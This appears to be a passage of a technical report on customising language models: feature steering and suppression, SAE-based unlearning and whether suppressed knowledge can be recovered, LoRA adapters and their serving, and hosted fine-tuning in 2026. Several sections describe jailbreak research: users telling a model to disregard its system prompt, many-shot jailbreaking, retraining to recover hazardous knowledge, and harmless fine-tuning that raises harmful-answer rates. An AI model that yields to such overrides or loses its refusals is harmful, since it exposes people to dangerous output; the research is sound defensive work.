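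Directions also transfer imperfectly between versions of a model. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B improved the chat version 74 per cent as much as its own vectors did, while vectors trained on the chat version improved the base version 28 per cent as much. One set taken from a mathematics model made a chat model of the same size worse. The company should therefore recompute the French direction when it updates its original model.

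## How well does feature suppression work, and does it remove an ability or hide it?

The support company could weaken French in its assistant's activations, write an instruction or train an adapter. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches on the same tasks in *AxBench*. They used the chat versions of two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and two layers in each. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the published labels of autoencoder features, and for each concept GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that included it. Each method then had to make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

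A language model judged each answer on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. Each score is 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A fluent, relevant answer with a clumsy mention of the concept gets an S of 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. If any of the scores is 0, S is 0 too, so an answer that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" gets 0 despite full marks for the concept. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues chose the best strength using five instructions and scored it on five others. The table shows averages over the two layers of each model.

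| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, a trained low-rank change to activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and add the concept | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting performed best, followed by the fine-tuning methods, and autoencoders were not competitive. An answer whose three scores are all above zero has an S of at least 1, so an average S of 0.17 means that at most about one answer in six had no zero scores. Prompting also improved the most with the larger model, presumably because larger models follow instructions better.

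### The reply to AxBench

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that AxBench had underrated autoencoders. Wu and colleagues had already conceded part of this argument. The feature labels came from an automatic process that tends to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas, so a feature could fail the test because its label was wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to Stack Exchange tags and got close to AxBench's LoRA score on Gemma 2 9B for several of their forums, but they still scored below prompting.

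The improvement came mainly from which features they kept and how they labelled them. When they ran 100 random features with the old labels through their own set-up, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, so their way of clamping features and their search for the best strength can't explain the improvement. (They describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept.) Sparser autoencoders made little difference, and checking each feature's effect on the output helped only modestly.

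AxBench had also tried using labelled examples to choose features. Features chosen this way were much better at detecting their concepts but slightly worse at steering, averaging 0.157 against 0.165. AxBench probably got a different result from Jørgensen and Hansen because it fixed its concepts in advance and needed a feature for every one, while they could drop any topic without a good match. Some autoencoder features evidently steer well, but a developer who needs a particular concept may still find no good feature for it.

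The comparison with LoRA is also inexact, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, not the new, simpler topics. Prompting did better on the new topics than on AxBench's, so a LoRA adapter trained on the new topics might have done better too.

Feature steering nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from less fluent or less relevant answers. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

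### Suppressing a concept instead of adding one

Both of these tests measure how well a method adds a concept, but the support company wants to suppress one. The two tasks may differ in difficulty, because a method that brings baseball into an answer about tax has to push the model towards text it would hardly ever write. Keeping French out of a reply only requires making another likely reply more probable than the French one.

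Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested suppression separately in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, a follow-up to AxBench. They trained a direction for each concept on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. Training made the answer with the concept more probable when they added the direction to the activations, and the answer without it more probable when they removed the direction. To suppress the concept, they subtracted a multiple of the direction. They rewrote the test requests to draw the concept out, and replaced the judge's concept score s with 2 − s so that an answer free of the concept got full marks.

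Prompting again scored higher than the trained directions. When instructed to avoid the concept, Gemma 2 2B averaged 1.40 and Gemma 2 9B averaged 1.44, compared with 1.07 and 0.97 for the trained directions. The comparison has no score for the unmodified model, so we can rank the methods but can't tell how much either one suppressed the concept.

The order reversed when users tried to override the instruction. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules of the kind a company might put in a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The user's message then told the model to disregard that instruction. The next table compares both tests on two larger models.

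| Model | Ordinary test, instruction | Ordinary test, direction | Override test, instruction | Override test, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

The two tests use different concepts, so scores can be compared only within the same test. In the override test, the instruction failed more often in the larger model. Wu and colleagues explain that a model that follows instructions better is also more likely to follow the instruction that cancels the rule. A subtraction in the activations is not part of the text, so a user has no instruction to cancel.

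They also tried many-shot jailbreaking, in which the user's message contains many example exchanges that break the rule. On Gemma 3 12B, the trained direction worked much better than an instruction placed before the message and about as well as one placed after it. However, the model sometimes revealed an instruction placed after the message.

For the support company, a written instruction is the better first choice, since few customers will try to trick the assistant into using French. Suppression becomes more attractive when users have a reason to get around the instruction. Wu and colleagues used only trained directions in these suppression tests, so the results don't cover autoencoder features.

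### A model that reads French but doesn't write it

Scoring a model's replies can't show whether it still has the underlying ability. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 study of Gemma 3, examined this with language-specific features. Ablating a single French feature suppressed the model's writing in French but left intact its comprehension of French and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

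This is close to ideal for the support company, whose assistant has to understand a complaint in French and answer it in English. The company probably wouldn't need a filter for French customers or a separate translation step.

The same result is a warning for developers who want to remove an ability, because the model still understood French during suppression, and a user could reach that ability without switching the suppression off. Counting only the French sentences in the model's output would have suggested that it had unlearned the language. Similarly, a model that never writes out a customer's address might still answer correctly when someone asks whether she lives in Lyon. The paper concludes that such interventions bias a model's output without changing its knowledge, and raises the question of whether fine-tuning works the same way.

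The experiment suppressed only one feature, evidently what Arad and colleagues call an output feature. Suppressing input features for French instead might well damage comprehension. The result therefore shows that suppression can hide an ability without removing it, but not that suppression always leaves the ability intact.

Editing an autoencoder's features also leaves alone any French that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which uses autoencoders to study how models settle on a language, measures the quality of the reconstruction as

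1 − ‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖

where h is the activation and ĥ the autoencoder's approximation. If the missing part is a quarter as long as the activation, the measure is 0.75.

### Unlearning with autoencoder features

Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. Researchers often test it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and computer security. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25 per cent of them right.

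Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* that ablating a feature, which means setting it to zero, was too weak to make a model unlearn knowledge. In Gemma 2B, they tested a feature that responds to text about natural selection and mutation and was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature at zero, the model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.99. The answer changed only when they clamped the feature to a negative value. At around −20, the model chose one particular wrong option with the same confidence.

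That doesn't look like a gap in knowledge, because a model that lacked the knowledge should spread its probability over the options. Farrell and colleagues wondered whether the encoder was only detecting the topic, and the large negative push was then disrupting the model whatever its direction. They tested this by keeping the encoder's detection but pushing in a random feature's direction instead. In Gemma 2 2B the unlearning became much weaker, so the particular direction mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well. The same procedure can therefore act on the relevant feature in one model and merely disrupt the computation in another.

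Suppressing 10 to 20 features stopped Gemma 2 2B from correctly answering a large share of the biology questions. But it reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, an established method that fine-tunes the model so that its activations on hazardous text point in a fixed random direction.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, reduced the damage by clamping features only when a text as a whole seems to concern the forbidden topic. Their program measures the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active. If that share exceeds a threshold that 95 per cent of ordinary texts stay below, the program clamps the selected features to a large negative value on every token; otherwise it changes nothing. On 522 biology questions that Gemma 2 2B had answered correctly whatever the order of the options, accuracy fell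 from 100 per cent to 29.64 per cent, compared with 50.00 for RMU and 59.22 for Farrell and colleagues' method. On MMLU questions selected in a similar way, accuracy stayed at 99.34 per cent.

Another of their tests shows how much the result depends on what the model is asked to do. They trained the model on a collection of news articles and then suppressed the features connected with those articles. Its score for answering questions about the articles dropped from 29.51 to 0.44, but its score for reproducing their text word for word dropped only from 21.15 to 11.80, which a publisher who wanted its articles removed from the model would be unlikely to accept.

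Both of these methods run alongside the model and leave its weights unchanged. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) makes the suppression permanent by training it into a low-rank adapter. The method first finds the features that are much more active on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field. One loss term then trains the adapter to keep those features weak on the hazardous text, a second keeps activations on the harmless text close to the original model's, and a third protects the fluency of ordinary writing near the topic. The developer needs the autoencoder only for training and can merge the finished adapter into the model.

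The table below gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on biology. The first three columns give accuracy in per cent, and fluency is on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency near the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |

CRISP brought accuracy on the hazardous questions closer to chance than RMU did, and removed less knowledge of harmless biology. In Gemma 2 2B, RMU reduced hazardous accuracy slightly further, to 27.8 per cent against CRISP's 29.7, but again removed more of the harmless knowledge. These scores cover only multiple-choice answers. Ashuach and colleagues write that traces of the hazardous knowledge may remain, and they leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

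The size of the autoencoder can also affect how selective suppression is. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught four small models facts about fictional authors and then weakened the features most specific to each author. They measured selectivity by dividing the increase in loss on the author to be forgotten by the increase on the other authors, so 1 means no selectivity. When they enlarged the dictionary from about 4,000 features to 64,000, selectivity rose from 3.08 to 6.06 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 1.08 to 5.52 in GPT-2 Large, but fell slightly in GPT-2 Small, from 2.34 to 2.03. They found no rule for choosing the layer.

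In the larger models, the bigger dictionaries mostly separated the forgotten author's features from the other authors' more cleanly. Even so, a selectivity of 6 means that the other authors suffered a sixth as much damage as the forgotten one. Hatua and colleagues warn developers not to present the method as "certified deletion", because the information stays in the weights and might be recoverable with the right prompt.

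### Does the knowledge come back?

Researchers can test for hidden knowledge by briefly training the model on related material. If the model then answers questions whose answers were not in that material, it must already have had at least part of the knowledge.

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether erased knowledge can be recovered. Its method, PISCES, uses autoencoder features to find the parts of the MLP weights that encode a concept, then edits those weights. After editing, Gemma 2 2B kept 14.3 per cent of its original accuracy on the erased concepts. This rose to 51.5 per cent after further training on texts about the concepts that left out the test answers. With the method that had come closest to PISCES in erasing the concepts, accuracy rose to 85.4 per cent after the same training. Llama 3.1 8B, edited with PISCES, reached 65.4 per cent.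 PISCES therefore made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it came back.

Accuracy before retraining is a poor guide to whether suppression removes an ability or hides it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) compares PISCES, CRISP and RMU on eight concepts, including baseball and uranium. All three left the models with between 2.5 and 8.2 per cent accuracy on open questions, so by this measure each might seem to have removed the concepts.

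Muhamed and colleagues ran a harsher test by training the models on the hazardous test questions themselves. RMU's protection failed quickly. When they applied their clamping only after this training, accuracy rose gradually with each pass over the questions. When they kept the clamping on during training, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for about six passes and then began to rise. Only RMU and clamping together kept it near 25 per cent for all ten passes.

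Since the training data included the test questions, any recovery reflects both what the model already knew and what it learned from that data. The test is better evidence of how well clamping works as a safeguard. It assumes that users can fine-tune the model through the provider's service but can't change the clamping code. Anyone with the weights can run the model without clamping and use the original model, with all its knowledge.

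Researchers can trace how a suppressed feature stays hidden in small networks. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained networks to compress 16 inputs into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained the networks to stop reconstructing one of the inputs. They measured detection by how often the output was higher when the input was present than when it was absent, so 0.5 is chance. Suppression lowered this to 0.505. Restoring a single number, the bias of the silenced output, raised it to 0.815. The signal had remained in the network, below the level at which the output responds.

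That recovery worked because the suppression training had left the network's first step, the squeezing, unchanged. When Samanta and colleagues trained this step too, restoring the bias gave only 0.501, and a simple classifier reading the four numbers did hardly better. More flexible classifiers still found traces. How deep a suppression goes therefore depends on which weights change, and suppression applied to the activations at run time changes none of them. A language model is far more complicated than this network, so the experiment illustrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

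Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested whether image classifiers kept hidden knowledge of a class after 12 kinds of unlearning. They took the autoencoder features for a forgotten class, such as birds, from the original model and restored them in the unlearned one at greatly increased strength. For two methods that had reduced accuracy on birds to zero, this returned accuracy to 100 per cent. Accuracy stayed at zero for a method that resets some of the layers.

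A high score on this test doesn't show that a model has kept the particular data someone asked to have removed, because the test feeds the original model's information back in. A classifier fine-tuned without any bird data also scored more than 95 per cent. Jang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to bird features it learned during its initial training on a much larger image collection.

### Habits of expression and information that must go

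The evidence favours suppression for habits of expression, such as the language of a reply, its length, a stock disclaimer or a favourite topic. Here the developer wants to keep the underlying ability, and an occasional lapse does little harm. If the support company's assistant replies in French once a week, a customer gets a good answer in the wrong language. Suppression can also be one of several safeguards against harmful answers when the provider runs the model on its own servers, as Farrell and colleagues suggest. In either case, the developer has to check what else suppression changes in the model.

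Suppression is the wrong tool when information must be removed completely, such as personal data that someone has a legal right to have erased, or dangerous knowledge in a model whose weights anyone can download. CRISP and PISCES train the suppression into the weights, which makes the information harder to recover than run-time clamping does, but neither guarantees that it can't be recovered. The reliable way to remove training data is to retrain the model without it, which is usually too expensive for a large model.

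Facts that a model learned through an adapter can be removed with little computation. Hatua and colleagues used low-rank adapters to teach their models about the fictional authors, so they could have deleted those facts by discarding the adapter, as long as it was still separate from the model or a copy of the original model existed. Likewise, if the support company finds a customer's address among its 3,000 training examples, it can delete the adapter, remove the example and train a new adapter in about 94 steps. Deleting the adapter won't remove the address if it was already in the text that the original model learned from.

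## What do companies use these methods for?

Companies commonly use low-rank adapters but rarely use feature suppression. They mostly use an adapter to train a model for one narrow, repetitive job. Writing the support company's brief English replies is a typical example.

### What companies train adapters to do

Many published examples involve SQL, a language for querying databases. A general model can usually write SQL but lacks the names of a company's own tables, and a developer can check a generated query by running it. Waters (2026), in *Run LoRA fine-tuning on Red Hat OpenShift AI with Ray*, shows developers how to use the software company Red Hat's platform to train an adapter for writing SQL. Nishihara and Moritz (2025) built a similar example with Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines. They generated many candidate queries with a Qwen model, evaluated them, and used the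 results as training data.

These tutorials come from companies that sell training tools, so they are better evidence that the method is practical than that customers use it. However, Microsoft reports that one customer, the property company CoStar, fine-tuned Mistral's small model Ministral 3B for home searches on Homes.com because it was cheaper and faster than a frontier model for a large volume of requests. This is the seller's account, and the fine-tuning may or may not have used an adapter.

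Companies also commonly use adapters to make a model answer in a fixed format that other programs can read. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tests a set-up meant to resemble a small firm's, with three adapters on one Qwen3 8B model. One adapter answers support questions, one drafts technical documents and one writes JSON, a standard format for structured data. A developer can also enforce a format without training, by preventing the model from choosing any token that would break it. However, Google warns that this can lower the quality of a fine-tuned Gemini model's answers, because the constraint was absent during training.

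Some developers fine-tune a model to give it a particular voice. In the OpenAI forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to play a character because a prompt and document retrieval had not given it a consistent personality. Adapters are also used to extract information from text. *LLM training and inference*, a tutorial for the distributed-computing framework Ray, trains one on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to pick out entities. Developers can train models for classification in much the same way, as in Alderete and colleagues' filter for unsafe prompts.

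Adapters also suit phones and other small devices, where storing a second model would take up too much space. Apple announced in 2024 that the language model built into its phones would switch between small adapters for different tasks. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, reviewed 62 research systems for running many variants of one model and found four designed for devices or other small machines. One of them, EdgeLoRA, handled 50 adapters in its main experiment and up to 1,000 in another.

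Kliukovkin also examined 7,051 public adapters for seven widely used models, which gives a better idea of ordinary practice. The median rank was 16, and only 2 per cent had a rank above 128. Three quarters of the adapters covered all seven weight matrices in each layer, and fewer than a tenth covered only the query and value matrices. Most developers evidently no longer use Hu and colleagues' attention-only adapters, in line with Thinking Machines' results.

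### The memory needed for 100 customers

Suppose the support company starts selling its assistant to other firms and wants a separate version for each of 100 customers. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, so 100 fully fine-tuned copies would take up 1,600 GB.

A rank-16 adapter on every weight matrix is twice the size of the rank-8 one, so by Thinking Machines' count it has about 44 million trained numbers, which take up 88 MB at 16 bits each. One shared model and 100 adapters therefore need

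16 GB + 100 × 0.088 GB = 24.8 GB

The full copies would fill twenty 80 GB graphics processors, leaving no memory for conversations. The shared model and all its adapters fit on one, with 55 GB left over. Real adapters match this estimate. The median adapter file for an 8-billion-weight model in Kliukovkin's sample was 160 MiB. Developers usually store adapters at 32 bits per number, and at 16 bits the same adapter takes up about 84 MB.

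### How one server runs many adapters at once

The server must fit the adapters into memory and also answer many customers at the same time. A model reads a prompt in one pass, then writes its answer one token per pass. Each later pass uses little of the processor's computing power if it serves only one conversation. In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) measured 11 milliseconds per pass for one short conversation and 13 milliseconds for 32 of them together.

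Servers therefore group conversations into batches, but ordinary batching works only if every conversation uses the same weights. If 32 customers each had their own merged model, the server would have to run the models one after another. Generating one more token for every customer would take 32 × 11 = 352 milliseconds, even if switching models took no time.

Punica solves this by computing the shared part and the adapters separately. Take a batch with two conversations from customer 1, one from customer 2 and one from customer 3, and call their activations x₁ to x₄. At each adapted weight matrix, the server does the following:

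1. It multiplies all four activations by the shared matrix W in one operation.
2. It groups the activations by customer and applies each customer's A: A₁ to x₁ and x₂, A₂ to x₃, and A₃ to x₄. A single program on the graphics processor does all of this.
3. It applies B₁, B₂ and B₃ to the results in the same way.
4. It adds each result to the shared one, so that customer 2, for example, gets Wx₃ + B₂A₂x₃, leaving out the scaling factor.

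Chen and colleagues found almost no difference in speed between a batch that used one adapter and a batch that used many. They report 12 times the throughput of existing systems, with 2 milliseconds added per token. The comparison gave those systems an advantage because, as Kliukovkin points out, it left out the time they would have needed to switch adapters.

A server can also load an adapter without making other customers wait. Copying one from the computer's main memory to the graphics processor takes about 2 milliseconds, while a typical pass takes around 30 milliseconds, according to Chen and colleagues. The server copies the adapter during the current pass, and the new conversation joins the next one. Punica sends each new conversation to the busiest processor that still has room, with a limit of 32 conversations per processor, so that the operator can switch off idle processors.

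*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) addresses memory fragmentation. While the model writes, the server stores the keys and values that attention has computed for the conversation so far, called the KV cache. The cache grows with every token and is cleared when the conversation ends. The server also loads and unloads adapters of different ranks, and over time the free memory breaks up into gaps too small to use.

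S-LoRA divides the graphics processor's memory into pages, each of which holds one vector of the model's width. A stored matrix of keys for 500 tokens takes up 500 pages, and a rank-16 adapter matrix takes up 16. Because both use the same kind of page, either can fill a gap left by the other. All adapters stay in main memory, and the server copies over only the ones needed for the current batch. It also checks the queue of requests to fetch the next adapters early. The number of adapters depends on the size of main memory, which is much cheaper than the graphics processor's memory. Sheng and colleagues served thousands of adapters from one graphics processor.

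These ideas are now standard in inference engines, the programs that run models on servers. According to Kliukovkin, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source engines, can both load and remove adapters while running and batch requests that use different adapters. The vLLM code credits Punica for its adapter routines, and SGLang's documentation credits both systems. When space runs out, both engines can drop the adapter that has gone unused the longest. llama.cpp, an engine popular for running models on personal computers, can use a different adapter for each request but doesn't batch requests that use different adapters.

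Researchers have reported large improvements since 2023, but their numbers are hard to compare. Kliukovkin found gains over "vLLM" ranging from a few per cent to 57.9 times, but "vLLM" referred to at least five different set-ups, including one with a merged copy of the model for every adapter. A system called LoRazor was up to three times as fast as vLLM's own multi-adapter mode with 128 adapters, but only 4 to 12 per cent faster with four. A company with only a few adapters probably gains little from the newer systems.

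If many conversations begin with the same long instructions, an engine can process them once and reuse the stored keys and values. This common shortcut is less useful with separate adapters. Each adapter changes the keys and values, so the engine has to process the instructions once per adapter.

A few adapters get most of the traffic. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes LoRAServe, a system designed for the needs of an unnamed company. According to Kliukovkin, the company had more than a thousand adapters for one model in one region, and the top five received over 70 per cent of requests. LoRAServe regularly estimates the demand for each adapter, spreads the adapters over the servers to balance the load, and fetches a moved adapter over a fast network when a request first needs it.

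### Hosted fine-tuning in late 2026

A company can also pay a provider to train and run the customised model. In 2024 OpenAI predicted that the vast majority of organisations would eventually develop customised models, and reported that lawyers preferred one such model's answers to GPT-4's 97 per cent of the time. But two years later it began to close its fine-tuning service. The first four dates below come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products it is retiring. OpenAI announced the last date in October.

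| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model for 60 days can't train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano |
| 6 January 2027 | Training ends for all remaining customers |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

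A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last day OpenAI allows training will normally be able to use the result for eight days. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes OpenAI's explanation to developers that newer models follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". This explanation is plausible and consistent with the strong results for prompting in AxBench. OpenAI may also have wanted to stop running old models for a small number of customers.

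Other providers still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft (2026), which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, ends support in two phases. Customers first lose the ability to train a model and later the ability to run it. In February, Microsoft set later dates for this, planning to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027 and those of GPT-4.1 for a year after training ends. It also offers fine-tuning of models with downloadable weights, including Ministral 3B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

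Google's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how to train a custom Gemini model from examples, and Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows how to train Gemini 3.5 Flash to summarise articles. Google allows adapter sizes (presumably ranks) of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and up to 10 million text examples. For models with downloadable weights, Google offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Its *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper and full fine-tuning as potentially higher in quality. Thinking Machines' experiments suggest that this difference in quality largely disappears on small datasets when the adapter is set up well.

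Amazon's SageMaker service lets customers attach adapters to a shared model, according to Kliukovkin. Sawers reported in May that Amazon's Bedrock service still offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude. Thinking Machines' Tinker gives developers more direct control of training, while the company runs the hardware. Tinker's documentation includes a guide to adapters, called *LoRA Primer*, and a list of models due for retirement.

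Smaller providers withdraw services too. Fireworks AI's *Natural-Language → SQL with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT)* now opens with a notice that the managed service it was written for has been discontinued. Fireworks AI won't accept new jobs or resume old ones, so customers have to move to a lower-level training interface.

### Why access to the weights matters

With a closed model such as Gemini, the provider decides which versions customers may fine-tune and what adapter sizes they can use. The customer supplies examples and gets access to a customised model, but can't use the adapter elsewhere, because it works only with the weights it was trained on. The customer also can't read or change the model's activations, which rules out feature suppression unless the provider offers it.

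With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the company can do all of this itself. It can choose any rank, merge the adapter or keep it separate, record activations, and use the same version for as long as it likes. OpenAI's decision therefore doesn't affect a company that trains adapters for Qwen or Llama.

Training also needs only modest hardware. Red Hat (2026) claims that its tools can fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model on a single 24 GB graphics processor, using QLoRA's 4-bit format, and that training takes about 70 per cent less memory than full fine-tuning. Its example code uses Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and three of the seven models in Kliukovkin's sample are also Qwen models.

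American companies also use such models in their products. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen. The maker of the coding tool Cursor has also built on a Chinese model.

Laurie Voss, who works for the software company Arize, told developers that a small elite of companies, including Cursor, continually trains models on data from its own products. Voss thinks everyone else now works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Sawers reports this in an article for Tessl, which sells such tools, so both Voss and Tessl have an interest in that conclusion.

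### Why products rarely use feature suppression

Goodfire, an interpretability company, made the clearest attempt to sell feature steering. Its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, published in November 2024, describes a product that let developers strengthen or weaken a model's autoencoder features. It suggests giving users a slider for reply length, adjusting the style for ten groups of customers, and offering a bigger discount when the model detects that a customer is angry. It calls the method "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning".

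Goodfire supports these claims with a chart of reply length at different steering strengths and a demonstration model that discusses consciousness. It refers to customers but names none, and some of the argument is overstated. For example, it claims that prompts, unlike the slider, can only turn conciseness on or off, but a prompt can easily ask for two sentences or five. In February 2026 the company added a notice that it had deprecated the demonstration interface and the programming interface for autoencoder features. Goodfire has continued its interpretability research, so the notice is evidence only about this product.

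This report has no verified case of a company using feature suppression in an ordinary commercial product. Companies don't have to disclose how their models work, so there may be unreported cases. But feature suppression has nothing comparable to the tutorials, thousands of public files and support in every major engine that adapters have.

Feature suppression requires access to a model's activations, which providers of closed models don't usually give. A company also has to find the features, for which it needs either an autoencoder for its particular model or matched sets of texts to compare.

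Serving software is another obstacle. Engines such as vLLM and SGLang can apply a different adapter to each conversation in a batch. To suppress different features for each customer, an engine would have to change the activations at a chosen layer for every token, using that customer's direction and strength. Developers can add code to do this, but they have to maintain it as the engine changes, and it may slow down every conversation in the batch.

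Ablation could partly avoid this problem, because a company can store it as a rank-one adapter and load the file into an existing engine. The file would probably have to leave out the matrix of starting vectors, so some of the feature could remain. Conditional suppression would still need special code.

Even with easier tools, many companies would have little reason to use suppression, because a written instruction takes less work and usually works better unless users try to override it.

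### The cost of changing models

An adapter works only with the model it was trained on. If a new model has wider layers, the old A and B have the wrong number of rows or columns, and the engine can't use them. If the sizes match, the adapter will load, but its effect is unpredictable because the new model may use different directions for the same concepts. A suppression has the same weakness.

Hosted models don't stay available for long. OpenAI's April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 will have been available for 21 months when it shuts down, and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 for 16 months. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but its table lists three months for GPT-4.1. A company that runs an open-weight model itself faces no shutdown date, but if it keeps an old model, it misses the improvements in newer ones.

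The support company can retrain the assistants for all 100 customers with a manageable amount of computing, because each training run takes about 94 steps. Testing them takes longer. If an employee spends 30 seconds reading each of 200 answers per assistant, that comes to 100 minutes per customer, or about 167 hours in total. The tests have to cover safety behaviour too, because fine-tuning can weaken it. The company also needs to have kept each customer's training examples, and some customers may have asked it to delete theirs.

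During the changeover, the company can run the old and new versions side by side. Two 8-billion-weight models with 100 adapters each take 49.6 GB, which fits on one 80 GB processor. It could then move customers over one at a time and move them back if something goes wrong.

In 2024, Goodfire noticed that many of its customers preferred to work on prompts and move quickly to new models rather than fine-tune. This makes sense, because a prompt needs testing on a new model but no retraining. Rinat Abdullin, the founder of an AI consultancy, says in Sawers' article that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives.

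### Prompting, document retrieval or an adapter

In document retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. This lets the model use information that wasn't in its training data. The table compares document retrieval with the other methods.

| Method | Best suited to | To make a change | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
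| Prompt | Rules that are easy to put into words | Edit the text | Retest |
| Document retrieval | Facts that change often | Edit the documents | Retest |
| Low-rank adapter | Habits that are easier to show than to describe | Retrain | Retrain and retest |
| Feature suppression | Habits that users might try to bring back | Adjust the strength or find a new direction | Find the direction again and retest |

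Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) recommends fine-tuning to make a model consistent, arguing that prompting and retrieval are useful but "do not change model behavior". Taken literally, this is wrong, because a prompt changes behaviour while it is in the context. Microsoft also has a financial interest in the advice, since it charges for each token of training. But the point about consistency is reasonable, and the forum user with the character wanted the same thing. Some habits are hard to put into words, and a few hundred good examples may convey a house style better than a page of instructions.

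Adapters can also shorten prompts. If the support company needs 2,000 tokens of instructions and examples to get the right style, and handles 10,000 conversations a day, the model processes 20 million extra tokens a day. An adapter could make most of them unnecessary. The saving is smaller if the engine stores the processed instructions and reuses them, which works well as long as all the conversations share one model and one adapter.

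The company's price list belongs in a document because prices change. An employee can correct a document in a minute, whereas an adapter would need retraining and might still mix up old and new prices. Goodfire likewise says that steering can't add new knowledge, because it only uses what the model already contains. The methods can also be combined. A program could look up the current price and put it in the prompt, and an adapter could keep the answer to two sentences.

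## Can training an adapter on harmless data weaken a model's safety behaviour?

Because of its post-training, a chat model normally refuses to explain how to build a bomb or defraud a bank. The support company's 3,000 examples contain only questions about invoices and passwords. The worry that training an adapter on such harmless data could still weaken those refusals goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), who found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that chat models complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary data.

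In a later paper, Qi and a different group of colleagues traced this fragility to the first few tokens of a reply. A model that begins with "I can't" usually goes on to refuse, and one that begins with "Sure" usually complies. All of the support company's example answers begin by helping, so training on them makes a helpful opening more probable, perhaps even after a request the model should refuse. (People can also remove a model's safety behaviour on purpose by training it on harmful answers, which is a different problem from losing it by accident.)

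### A sharp rise in harmful answers

In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on ordinary datasets for three epochs (passes over the data), then gave the adapted models harmful requests from three benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer, averaged over 12 training datasets.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Qwen2 7B, before | Qwen2 7B, after |
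|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 4.0 | 22.4 | 3.6 | 19.2 |
| AdvBench | 0.2 | 23.3 | 0.6 | 18.6 |
| HEx-PHI | 4.0 | 22.2 | 4.7 | 30.8 |

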